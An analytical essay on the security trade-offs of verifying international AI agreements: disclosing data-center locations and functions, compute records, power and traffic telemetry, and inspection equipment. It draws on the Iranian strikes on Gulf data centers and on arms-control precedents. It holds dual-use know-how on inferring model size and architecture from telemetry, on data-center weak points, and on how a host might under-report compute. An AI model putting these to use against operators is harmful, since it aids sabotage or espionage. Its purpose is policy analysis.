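- **July 21, Bahrain.** After a ceasefire broke down, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure with cruise missiles. CNBC could not verify this, wrote Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026), in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*. Three days later the Guard claimed to have destroyed Amazon's remaining building there, according to RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026). Tom's Hardware's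 *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* accepts that cruise missiles hit the site but attributes the word "destroyed" to Iranian state media.

The episode most relevant to disclosure was a threat rather than a strike. On April 3 an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, threatened in a video to destroy American-linked energy and technology sites in the region if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. The video then showed, from above, the construction site of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American partners. The caption read, "Nothing stays hidden from our sight, though hidden by Google."

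Accounts differ on how Google's imagery showed the site. The Next Web describes a blurred satellite view, while eWeek's *Iran Threatens 'Annihilation' of OpenAI’s $30B Stargate Data Center in Abu Dhabi* describes what looked like empty desert on Google Maps. The empty desert could be an old image, so it isn't certain that anyone obscured the site on purpose. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location shown in the video, near an air base that hosts American troops. The location had not been public, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

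Iran, a weaker space power than China or Russia, had therefore learned the address even though it was kept quiet. This is good evidence that p₀, the risk without disclosure, is already high for a giant campus, but poor evidence about a small cluster inside an ordinary office building, because the planned campus covered 26 square kilometers of flat desert. Iran had not carried out the threat by June, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*.

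### Why function may be the more valuable secret

Iran knew where the Amazon sites were, but RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from a British defense think tank, says it is "highly unlikely" that Iran knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. Cloud providers don't publish lists of their customers or say where they run each customer's work, and they can move that work between regions. Iran therefore had little reason to be confident that the strikes would weaken any country's military.

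Iran attacked anyway, and RUSI's suggested explanation is that the strikes made the Gulf look less safe for investors, imposed costs on American companies, and interrupted ordinary life in the UAE. An attacker can achieve all of that by hitting almost any American-owned data center. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and Georgia Tech's article suggests that it may also have hit the data centers simply because it could. They are large and fairly fragile, and they have no air defenses of their own.

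Keeping a data center's function secret does not protect it from an attacker of this kind, and may even have added to the danger. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, according to Iran's Fars news agency, the aim in Bahrain was "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Taken literally, this means that Iran bombed a building partly to find out what was in it, though the explanation may well have been an excuse made up afterwards.

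Against a rival state that wants to stop a particular AI project, however, what each data center is used for looks like a more valuable secret than where it is. Suppose a host is training a model the rival fears on one of ten similar clusters, and the rival can disable two before the host reacts. If the rival knows all ten addresses but not which cluster is doing the training, it has a 20% chance of hitting the right one. If it knows which one, the chance is close to 100%. Disclosing function would therefore add about 80 percentage points to the rival's chance, while an official list of addresses would add nothing because the rival already had them. The numbers are invented, and a host could train on several clusters at once or move the job if it saw an attack coming, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion seems to hold anyway.

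Knowing what each site is used for would help a rival choose a target, but it is also what the rival most needs to know to detect cheating, since addresses alone don't show whether a host is holding back. A host could reduce the danger by delaying its reports, for example by reporting in April what each cluster did from January to March. The report would be less useful for choosing a target if the host had since moved its work. It would still expose cheating, but a secret training run might finish before the report arrives. The delay also wouldn't help if the rival could infer what a site does from its power use or job logs.

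### Should sabotage be part of the plan?

Some strategists want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, first through covert action and cyberattacks, then by physically attacking data centers if necessary. Because each state expects this, none makes the bid. The three writers think the threat already exists, since AI projects are fairly easy to disrupt, and they want governments to make it more stable.

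Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also favor inspections, so that a state does not have to rely on spying alone when it decides whether a project is dangerous enough to attack. Openness would make a mistaken attack on a harmless cluster less likely, but it would also make a deliberate attack on a dangerous one more likely to succeed. Hendrycks and his coauthors can welcome both effects, because a host that knows its project is exposed has a reason not to start it. The host will probably see the second effect as a reason to keep inspectors out.

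Critics such as Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), written for the research organization RAND, reply that the nuclear comparison is misleading. In the Cold War, each superpower threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which nobody could have missed. Deterrent sabotage requires a state to strike first on uncertain evidence about a computer program, possibly against a nuclear-armed country that has attacked no one. The threat may not be believable, and carrying it out could start a war.

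Sabotage might also cause only a short delay, since a developer can keep copies of its weights and code in several places and resume work on other chips. Defenders of the strategy can answer that the many chips in a frontier cluster are hard to replace quickly, and that even a few months' delay matters when the dispute is over who develops the technology first.

The Gulf war offers some evidence on both points. Damaging a data center was cheap and the damage lasted, which supports the claim that these sites are vulnerable. But most of Amazon's customers moved their work elsewhere, and a developer with spare clusters could do something similar. The strikes also did not escalate in orderly steps. Within five weeks Iran had gone from hitting two buildings to naming 18 technology companies as legitimate targets and threatening a $30 billion campus. The comparison is limited because the countries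 were already at war and Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

### Can openness protect a site?

A host might hope that disclosure would mark its data centers as civilian, and this hope has some legal basis. As RUSI explains, a military may attack a data center that the enemy's armed forces own or operate, but not one that a company runs for civilian customers. An attack on a site that does both military and civilian work can be lawful if the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. Attackers currently have trouble telling these cases apart, so a credible statement that a cluster does no military work would remove one argument for bombing it.

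Declaring a data center civilian only helps protect it if the attacker cares whether it is. American rules already require cloud companies to keep military data in the United States or on American bases unless they get special authorization, according to legal researchers quoted by Georgia Tech. Those rules were public before March 1, but Iran could still point to reports that the American military was using an AI model that runs on AWS, without having to show that the model ran in Bahrain. A declaration can also go out of date within hours, because a provider can load military work onto the same machines. And once a host has certified some of its sites as civilian, a rival will look harder at the others.

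Disclosure is more likely to prevent an attack when the two states are not at war. The danger then is that one side mistakes an ordinary commercial cluster for a secret bid for dominance. An honest site list that matched the worried side's own satellite pictures would ease that fear, but probably only a little unless the host also disclosed something about what the sites are used for. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends satellite pictures as one independent check on future AI agreements.

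### Secrecy, distance and concrete

The simplest protection is to give the site list only to the rival's government or a neutral body instead of publishing it. This keeps small and obscure sites hidden from terrorists and from hostile states outside the agreement, though it doesn't protect against a rival that has the list. A host can also withhold site layouts. To check a declared number of chips, a rival may need to know the total power a building can draw, but it doesn't need a diagram of the backup systems. Kahn points out that data centers depend on exposed equipment that an attacker can disable without touching the server halls. Because that equipment is exposed, some of the layout will always be visible from above. Keeping the rest secret would require local officials to stop putting it online, which residents worried about noise and pollution might reasonably oppose.

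A host can also make the information less useful to attackers by spreading its chips across many sites. The UAE originally planned a single five-gigawatt campus, but after the attacks, officials began to favor a network of data centers across the country, four people told Reuters for the report in The Straits Times. Spreading chips out helps only if the attacker cannot reach every site. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* reports that Amazon's separate zones offered limited protection once Iran had damaged several facilities in the same region. Dispersal also makes training harder, because training depends on very fast links between chips, and it gives inspectors more sites to visit.

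Hardening makes a site more difficult to damage even when everyone knows where it is. The UAE is considering missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling. It may also put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that such measures are expensive and may not stop a long campaign by swarms of cheap drones or an attack on the power supply outside the site.

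Building data centers underground protects them from bombs but makes verification harder, because it hides much of what satellites use to estimate computing capacity. To a suspicious rival, this looks like preparation for cheating. The more a host protects its sites this way, the more it may have to disclose by other means, such as declaring chip counts and allowing visits. This could still be worthwhile for the host, because telling a rival about a bunker is less dangerous than telling it about a site with exposed chillers.

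### How India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites

For more than three decades, India and Pakistan have told each other where their nuclear facilities are, despite their hostility. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, much as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. On December 31, 1988, the two countries signed an agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. It covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, fuel factories, and stores of significant amounts of radioactive material. Each country must give the other the latitude and longitude of its sites every January 1.

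The agreement entered into force on January 27, 1991, and the exchanges began on January 1, 1992, according to *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Diplomats hand over the lists simultaneously in New Delhi and Islamabad, and neither government publishes them. The agreement provides for no inspections, so each side has to check the other's list against its own intelligence. In 1992, each country reportedly left one enrichment plant off its list.

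The exchanges continued through the Kargil war of 1999 and a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002. In May 2025, India and Pakistan fought for four days with missiles, drones and aircraft, and rumors spread that India had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said that no nuclear facility in Pakistan had released radiation. Relations stayed frozen afterwards, but RNA Media's *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties* (2026) reports that the governments exchanged lists again on January 1, 2026. News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026) reports that it was the 35th consecutive exchange.

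So enemies can keep sharing the locations of valuable sites even after going to war. It is unclear how much the pledge protected the sites, because both governments had strong reasons for restraint without it. An attack on a reactor could spread radioactive material across a shared border, and an attack on anything connected with nuclear weapons could start a nuclear war. Bombing a data center carries neither danger, so a promise not to do it is easier to break.

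An AI version of the pledge would also need to define what it protects. The world has more than ten thousand data centers, and most have nothing to do with frontier AI, so the parties might list only clusters above a certain number of chips and protect only the sites on that list. A host would then have a reason to declare every cluster above the threshold, because the pledge would not cover any it left out. Such a pledge conflicts at least partly with *Superintelligence Strategy*, because a state cannot promise to leave a declared data center alone and also threaten to sabotage it. The parties could make an exception for a host that breaks the limits on training, but they would have to agree on who decides whether it has.

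A pledge between the United States and China would not have stopped the drones on March 1, because Iran would not have been a party to it. To protect its sites from attackers outside the agreement, a host would still have to rely on air defenses and on its rival keeping the list of sites secret, as India and Pakistan do with theirs.

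## What could a rival learn from detailed compute records?

Compute records are the most direct way for a rival to learn what the chips in a data center are doing, which it can't tell from the location alone. The records can also reveal how the host works, because an entry that accounts for an hour of chip time may also show when the host ran an experiment.

Cloud companies already keep most of these records. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) found that providers routinely collect billing hours, power use and network load to charge customers and fix faults, but normally cannot inspect a customer's code or data. A developer that rents its chips therefore already shares much of this information with an outside company. The added risk comes from giving a copy to someone with a reason to study it.

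### What each kind of record shows

| Record | Compliance question | Collateral information |
|---|---|---|
| **Chip inventory** | How much computing could the host do? | Reserve capacity and buying plans |
| **Network layout** | Which chips could work together on one training run? | Bottlenecks, and any section walled off for government work |
| **Utilization** | How much computing did the chips actually do? | How efficiently the host trains |
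| **Job logs** | What did the host use the chip time for? | Pace of experiments, failed runs, customers |
| **Power readings** | Does the electricity used match the logs? | When training starts and stops, and at which site |
| **Outages** | Why were some chips idle? | Fragile equipment and repair times |
| **Traffic volumes** | Did chips elsewhere take part in the job? | Customer demand, and how the host splits a model among its chips |

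A chip inventory is fairly harmless on its own, since outsiders can already estimate a large site's capacity from its cooling equipment. It reveals more when combined with utilization records. If these show that a host keeps 30,000 of its 100,000 chips free, a rival learns how much computing the host could add to a project in an emergency. Daley lists how quickly a state can mobilize its computing among the things a monitor might discover.

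Utilization also shows how good the host's engineers are. Chips never reach their theoretical maximum speed in training, because they spend time waiting for data and for each other. Baker and colleagues write that training runs commonly reach about 50% of the maximum. If a host's records showed 65%, a rival would learn that a better method exists, but not necessarily what it is.

A rival needs outage records to tell whether a cluster's meters have stopped reporting activity because the cluster is broken or for some other reason. The same records would interest a saboteur. If a log shows that one failed pump stopped 20,000 chips for six days, it also identifies a pump worth attacking. Daley adds that patterns of outages could reveal how reliable a whole country's computing is.

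Job logs probably reveal the most incidental information. They can show how many experiments a developer runs, how large they are and which ones it abandons. Some developers have still published theirs. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) describes a log from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that covers 880,000 jobs from March to August 2023, or about 4,800 a day, including pretraining, fine-tuning and answering requests. The laboratory evidently thought it could release this log without much harm, though a log of last week's jobs would be more sensitive.

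None of these records proves that a job was what the host said it was. A stricter check would rerun part of the job in a data center that both sides trust, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that this requires access to the host's code, which might by then be among the most sensitive information a government has. Hosts will therefore prefer to offer records that don't expose the code, such as a job's size, timing and power use.

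### From a chip count to a model's size

Suppose a host reports that it trained a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip can do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and utilization was 40%. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the total is

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

This directly shows whether a reporting rule covers the run. An American executive order, issued in 2023 and rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At about three times that threshold, this run would have been covered.

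A rival can also use the same total to guess the model's size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for a fixed amount of computing, a developer gets the best model by training on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter (in practice, per weight). This is known as the Chinchilla rule. Training takes roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, so a model with N parameters trained this way needs about 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², operations. Setting this equal to 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> gives about 1.6 trillion parameters and 32 trillion tokens.

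The rule works fairly well for some models. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) notes that Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for 54 days. With the same assumptions about speed and utilization, the rule predicts about 500 billion parameters, and the model has 405 billion. But for the 8-billion-parameter model in the same family, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, the rule predicts 77 billion, almost ten times too many. Meta trained this small model for far longer than the rule recommends, which costs more at first but makes the model cheaper to run.

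Other methods have made the guess even less reliable. In a "mixture of experts" model, each token passes through only some of the parameters, so the amount of computing depends on the active parameters and is a poor guide to the total. If the host in the example used 200 tokens per active parameter and activated one parameter in twenty, its model would have about half a trillion active parameters and ten trillion in total. Developers also spend a growing share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results, and which the Chinchilla rule does not cover. The total number of operations now gives little more than a rough idea of scale.

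The rival also can't tell from the total whether the host left out some computation. If the host reported 40% utilization but achieved 50%, its chips could have done 7.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> more operations than it reported, enough to train a model like the largest Llama 3 twice. The rival therefore has good reason to ask for more detailed records, which also narrow its guesses about the model.

### What researchers have recovered from traffic and power

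The best evidence about network traffic comes from researchers trying to fix slow training jobs. Jiang and colleagues worked on a Huawei cloud platform whose customers did not tell the operator how they had set up their jobs. The researchers used only traffic records from the network switches, which typically include each transfer's sender, receiver, start time, duration and size, but not its contents.

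The method relies on chips' regular communication patterns during training. Chips working on the same job exchange data only with each other, so a map of these exchanges shows which chips belong to each job. Within a job, the pattern shows how the host has divided the work. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the model and pass along intermediate results in transfers of equal size. In data parallelism, several copies of the model each process different text, then combine their updates in large bursts of varying size at the end of each step.

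The software used one minute of records to identify 19 training jobs on 2,880 chips, and the researchers confirmed the result with the people running the jobs. In five jobs with 1,024 chips, it correctly classified every link between chips as pipeline or data parallelism. It also reconstructed the timing of a job's steps to within 0.3%.

A rival could use traffic records to learn how the host divided its model among chips. *The Life of a Token* (2026), a tutorial on how training produces network traffic, observes that publications often omit this detail or report it inconsistently. The records would not reveal the training data or code, so a rival would learn how the host organizes a run but still have to work out much of the training method.

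Experiments with power readings show less about the model but need less access. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine routine readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, on nine types of Nvidia chip. Across 1,404 runs, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and sorted them into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. Accuracy barely fell when they kept only one in every 256 measurements.

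Power and heat readings can reveal details of a model's design. Rahman and Tajdari call their readings privacy-preserving because nobody has to look at the weights, the training data or the settings, but that seems too generous. In *Energon* (2025), Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues used power and heat readings available to an ordinary user of a machine to identify a model's family with an average accuracy of over 89%, and to classify details of its architecture, such as its layers, with 100% accuracy. But they tested publicly available models, so their software could learn from known designs. A rival studying a secret model with a new design would have no such examples to compare it with.

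For whole sites, the evidence comes from simulation. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) modeled a meter on a facility's power supply. During training, power rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. This cycle repeats about once a second, and a meter taking two readings a second can detect it. The cycle's speed depends on the size of the model, the amount of text in each step, how the host has divided the work, and the hardware. A rival could not deduce all of these from the speed alone, but if the speed changed while the hardware stayed the same, the rival would know that the host had changed something about its training.

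A spy can sometimes learn a model's architecture without any compute records. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues reconstructed the architecture of models running on consumer graphics cards from radio emissions picked up to six meters away. This raises the baseline risk for a computer in an ordinary office, but probably raises it only slightly for a guarded hall with thousands of chips running at once.

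### How harmless entries add up

A rival would combine the entries in a compute record, whereas most host officials would check each entry separately for anything it gives away. Jiang and colleagues' software also had to combine data, because the switches could not detect traffic between chips inside the same machine. Once the researchers added a plan of which chips sat in which machine, the software could group the chips into complete jobs.

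A rival can learn more by combining the earlier guess about model size with a second record. At the end of each training step, the copies of a conventional model exchange roughly one correction per parameter, so the traffic per step grows with the number of parameters. Suppose this traffic suggests half a trillion parameters. Dividing the 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 6 and then by half a trillion gives about 100 trillion tokens. This tells the rival roughly how much text the host used, although neither record contains that figure, and that a leading developer thinks 200 tokens per parameter is worth paying for. Compressed traffic or a mixture-of-experts design would make this calculation wrong, but a rival with the job logs might notice that too.

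Leaving an entry out of the records does not necessarily hide the work, because compute accounting shows how much chip time is missing. Labeling the gap "government work" would resolve doubts about compliance only if the rival believed the label, and it would also reveal the size of the government's project. After a year of monthly reports, the rival could see whether the project was growing and whether it sped up during a crisis.

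Daley suggests that a rival could estimate when a developer will finish its next model by combining even narrow reports with satellite pictures and information about hiring, publications and the movement of supplies. If the company hires a team of chemists and shortly afterwards uses a whole cluster for a three-month run, the rival might also infer what the model is for. Each clue is weak, but the rival can decide where to send its spies without being certain.

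Daley warns that a rival could search stored records with stronger models. This matters less for secrets that lose their value quickly. Knowing which experiments a developer ran in 2026 may be worthless in 2029 if everyone trains models differently by then. Knowing a government customer's habits, or the order in which a state shifts its chips to military work in an emergency, could remain useful much longer.

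### What happens if someone breaks into the recipient's database?

Compute records can be stolen even from an honest recipient. As a made-up example, suppose a host has a 10% chance of having its records stolen in a given year, and an inspector who holds a copy has a 5% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that thieves get at least one copy is 14.5%, so sharing adds 4.5 percentage points. A single inspector's database could also hold the records of every host in an agreement, which would make it a far more attractive target than any one company's.

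Something similar happened to the United States government in January 2024. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect other organizations from hackers, also ran a database for a program meant to keep terrorists away from dangerous chemicals. Companies had to report which chemicals they held, how they stored them and how their sites were laid out. Plants covered by the program also had to submit an assessment of their weaknesses, a security plan, and the names of employees and visitors to be checked against a terrorist watchlist.

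CISA (2024) told the companies in a June letter that an intruder had access from January 23 to 26. The intruder got into a device that the agency used for remote connections, then installed a tool for sending it commands. CISA took the system offline on the day it noticed. Its investigators found no sign that the intruder had copied any data or moved beyond the device. The agency had encrypted the records, and the intruder could not reach the keys.

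The encryption therefore seems to have worked. But CISA could not rule out that someone had seen the files, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the agency notified organizations representing more than 100,000 people. CISA had never collected contact details for the people it had checked against the watchlist, which protected their privacy but meant it had to ask their employers to pass on the warning.

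The age of the files should worry an AI host more. They dated from June 2007 to July 2023, when Congress let the program's legal authority expire. Six months later, the government still held the security plans. An AI agreement could end just as abruptly, leaving the parties with each other's records and much less reason to protect them.

### How can a host make its records less revealing?

The simplest protection is to report **coarser figures**. Kimpson and colleagues' method needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second, so reporting one average per minute hides the training rhythm but not the fact that training is happening. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) explains that training looks like a large and fairly steady industrial load even in hourly data, while inference varies as people send requests. A rival could therefore still see which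 site does the training and when it starts. To conceal that, the host might have to report only monthly totals or combine several sites into one figure.

Baker and colleagues note that measuring a whole data center gives larger errors than measuring individual chips, because the rival has to guess how much power went to cooling and other equipment. In the 90-day example, an uncertainty of 5% amounts to about 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is more than the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the European Union's AI Act starts to presume that a model poses systemic risks. Measuring individual chips takes thousands of meters instead of a few, however, and the data center measurement may be good enough if the agreement only limits runs of 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

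**Delay** works best for protecting secrets that soon lose their value, such as which experiment a team is running this month. It gives much less protection to information about bottlenecks that take years to fix. It also gives a host time to cheat undetected. If the host starts a forbidden 90-day run on January 1 and reports each quarter three months late, the rival first learns of the run at the end of June, almost three months after the model was finished.

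Deletion dates limit what a future thief or a future AI system can search. The CISA case is a good argument for them, especially for a rule requiring that everything be deleted when an agreement ends. But if an employee reveals in 2029 that the host cheated in 2027, and the records are gone, the rival cannot check the claim. The host also cannot confirm that the rival deleted its copies.

Both problems become smaller if the host keeps the detailed records. It could give the rival a cryptographic hash of each file, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. If a dispute arose, the host would produce the original and the rival would check it against the code. Inspectors could read the original on site under supervision, as Baker and colleagues say International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors do with the logs of their monitoring devices. The rival could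 no longer search the records at any time with any software it chose. The host could also withhold a file by falsely claiming to have lost it, and a hash cannot show that the file was accurate when the hash was computed.

**Split custody** means that no single body holds all the records. One office might keep the chip inventories and another the power readings, or the parties could encrypt the archive so that opening it takes a key from each side. A thief would then have to break in twice. But a rival also catches false entries by comparing different records, so keeping the files apart protects a cheating host as well as an honest one. A host that holds one of the keys can also stall by refusing to use it. The rival would find a refusal suspicious, but an honest host with military secrets might refuse too.

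The most promising arrangement is probably for the host to give the rival monthly totals, hand over hashes of the detailed records, and keep the records themselves. Inspectors would read those records on site only when the totals did not add up. This would do little against a host that falsified its logs and totals consistently. To catch that, the rival would need measurements the host does not control.

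### Confidentiality rules in Europe and California

Existing AI laws protect reported information mainly by restricting what officials and companies may do with it. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators can ask developers of general-purpose models for documentation that includes the architecture, the number of parameters, the training time and the computing used. Someone who stole this file could read the model's size directly instead of estimating it with the Chinchilla rule. Article 78 of the Act requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, request only what is strictly necessary, maintain adequate cybersecurity, and delete data once they no longer need it. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the Union only if they have a confidentiality arrangement with them.

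Under these rules, a European regulator loses little assurance because it still sees the file, while a foreign rival loses nearly all of it because it has to accept the regulator's conclusion. "As soon as it is no longer needed" is also a vaguer limit than a fixed date, and officials who might want to reopen a case will tend to think they still need the data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires much less technical detail. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they do not have to disclose job logs or power readings. They may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. When they do, they must describe and justify the redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also exempts incident reports from California's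 public records act, so a rival cannot obtain them through a public records request.

SB 53's five-year rule preserves the evidence without adding another copy to a government database. But a reader of the redacted document can't tell whether a redaction protects a secret or hides a failure, and the law doesn't give foreign governments a right to see the original. An agreement between rivals could also leave the full record with the host, but it would have to give the other side a right to see it and set a deadline for granting access.

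## Could inspections give attackers a way into the computer systems?

The host writes its own job logs, so a rival that doubts them will want measurements from instruments the host does not control. Someone has to carry those instruments into the data center, connect them, and repair them, and an attacker could use any of these steps to get into the host's computers. But a data center already admits repair crews, equipment suppliers and software vendors, and attackers already exploit them. The added risk depends mostly on what the inspectors' equipment connects to and whether the host can be sure what is inside it.

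### How access can become a way in

| Route | How it could help an attacker | Similar risks that hosts already run |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment that inspectors bring** | A laptop, camera or sensor could contain hidden electronics or malicious software | Technicians' laptops and test equipment |
| **Monitors that stay on site** | The attacker has years instead of hours, and every repair or update is a chance to change the device | Power meters and suppliers' fault monitoring |
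| **Remote accounts** | Anyone who steals an inspector's password can see what the inspector sees | Support accounts for vendors |
| **Contractors** | Interpreters and installers may get inside with less vetting than the inspectors | Cleaners, electricians and guards |
| **Knowledge of the site** | The names of systems, suppliers and staff help an attacker plan an intrusion or choose whom to recruit | Former employees and leaks from suppliers |

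An inspector can open most of these routes by accident. If a third country's spies have infected an honest inspector's laptop, the host is in as much danger as if the inspector were a spy. Giving an inspector a remote account also makes the host depend on the inspector's security, which may be poor. The 2024 intrusion at CISA, for example, began with a device for remote connections.

Inspectors keep what they learn, such as which company maintains the cooling system, even after the host closes accounts and removes devices. If they interview staff, they may also learn who holds which keys and who is unhappy at work. That would help an intelligence service decide whom to approach, perhaps years after the visit.

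### Spying and sabotage

A spy has to get information out of the data center, while a saboteur only has to get a command in or leave behind a device that acts by itself. The host can therefore reduce the two dangers separately. If a monitor's only connection to the outside carries data outward, nobody can use that connection to send it commands. The monitor could still leak secrets, so the host also has to check what the monitor sends.

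The risk also depends on how the monitor is attached. A current probe around a power cable, like the one Gargiulo and Kulp used to identify AI workloads, doesn't carry the host's data. A monitor that network traffic has to pass through could copy, block or alter that traffic.

Attackers could sabotage the hardware by damaging chips, swapping parts for faulty ones, or interfering with the controls that keep the chips cool. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), guidance from an American law firm, warns that foreign adversaries may target cooling systems and building-management software. It cites an example from outside the industry. In October 2026, attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature, and the affected stores had to throw away stock. A rival that wants to know how much heat a cluster produces might ask for a login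 to the building's control system, but the host would be much safer installing a separate thermometer.

An attacker who merely interrupts a training run achieves little, because developers expect interruptions and restart from the last saved copy. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites Meta's figures for its largest Llama 3 model, whose training was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Quietly corrupting the data or the calculations could do more harm, since the developer might spend months training a worse model before noticing. Frequent ordinary failures would also make deliberate ones harder to recognize.

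A rival might also install a way in and leave it unused. WilmerHale notes that American agencies have warned of state-sponsored attackers gaining access to infrastructure networks so that they can disrupt them in a future crisis. A monitor that has caused no problems for three years could therefore still be used in an attack, especially if the rival believes in deterring AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

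### The two tests that equipment has to pass

Arms-control specialists divide the equipment problem into two tests. Certification is the host's check that a device reveals nothing beyond the agreed measurement and does nothing hidden. Authentication is the inspector's check that the device works as specified and that the host has not rigged it. (The word has nothing to do with passwords here.)

A device can pass either test alone fairly easily. A host would trust a device that it built itself and never let the inspector touch, and an inspector would trust one that never left the inspector's hands. Passing both tests is hard because each side wants to be the last to handle the device. The host could replace a part if it kept the device overnight after the inspector's check, and the inspector could add a part if the inspector had the device last.

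The New START treaty between the United States and Russia gave the host the advantage over inspectors. Inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it 30 days before an inspection. The host could then examine it for eight hours and partly take it apart, with the inspector present. Between uses, the host kept the equipment in a store it controlled. The inspectors could make only limited checks of their own, but they also had only limited measurements to take. An AI monitor that reads network traffic for years would need far more complicated electronics, and a rigged one could hide far more.

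### Why neither side can choose the supplier

If an American company makes the monitors for Chinese data centers, China will suspect that the company has added something for American intelligence, even though American inspectors may be satisfied. If a Chinese company makes them, the Americans will suspect it of working for China. A supplier in a neutral country helps only if both sides also trust the companies that supply its parts, which is hard because few companies make advanced chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of using AI chips' built-in features for verification.

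A 2025 dispute showed how a host may react to monitoring functions in a foreign product. On July 31, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned the American chip company Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip for the Chinese market. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips and turn them off remotely, and demanded an explanation of their "backdoor safety risks". A backdoor is a hidden way around a device's security. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any.

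The regulator relied on what Americans had said rather than on a public test of the chip. TRT World quotes it as saying that American lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips, and it claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* connects the complaint to the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both houses of Congress introduced that May. It would have required location tracking in AI chips subject to export restrictions.

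China may have had other motives. Washington banned H20 sales to China in April and later reversed the ban, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said would keep China "addicted" to American technology. His remark gave China good reason to steer its companies away from Nvidia, whether or not the chips had a backdoor.

Even so, the dispute concerned functions that would be useful for verification. A chip that reports its location could help a rival confirm a declared cluster's location, but could also help it find and bomb a hidden one. Remote shutdown could enforce a limit on training, but could also stop an entire country's AI services during a war. Nvidia's denial could not settle the matter, because showing that a chip's known functions work does not prove that it has no hidden ones.

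China might more readily accept a documented function that it had negotiated than one it suspected a foreign company of hiding. Both sides could examine the documented function and agree on who controls it. Baker and colleagues recommend particular caution with monitoring that also serves as enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. A Chinese host would still have to believe that there was no second, undocumented switch.

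### Joint design and random choice

American weapons laboratories have described a procedure that lets the host and the inspector check the same equipment. They first design the device together, so both know its circuits and software. The host then examines several identical copies. The inspector picks one at random for the visit and takes at least one other home to dismantle. The rest stay in storage under seals from both sides. The two sides then test the chosen copy together and use it.

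The host has examined every copy of the equipment, so it can accept whichever one the inspector picks. The inspector gets some assurance because the host could not know which copies would be dismantled. Dismantling an unused copy is also the practical choice, since hosts usually refuse to let equipment leave the country once it has recorded secrets.

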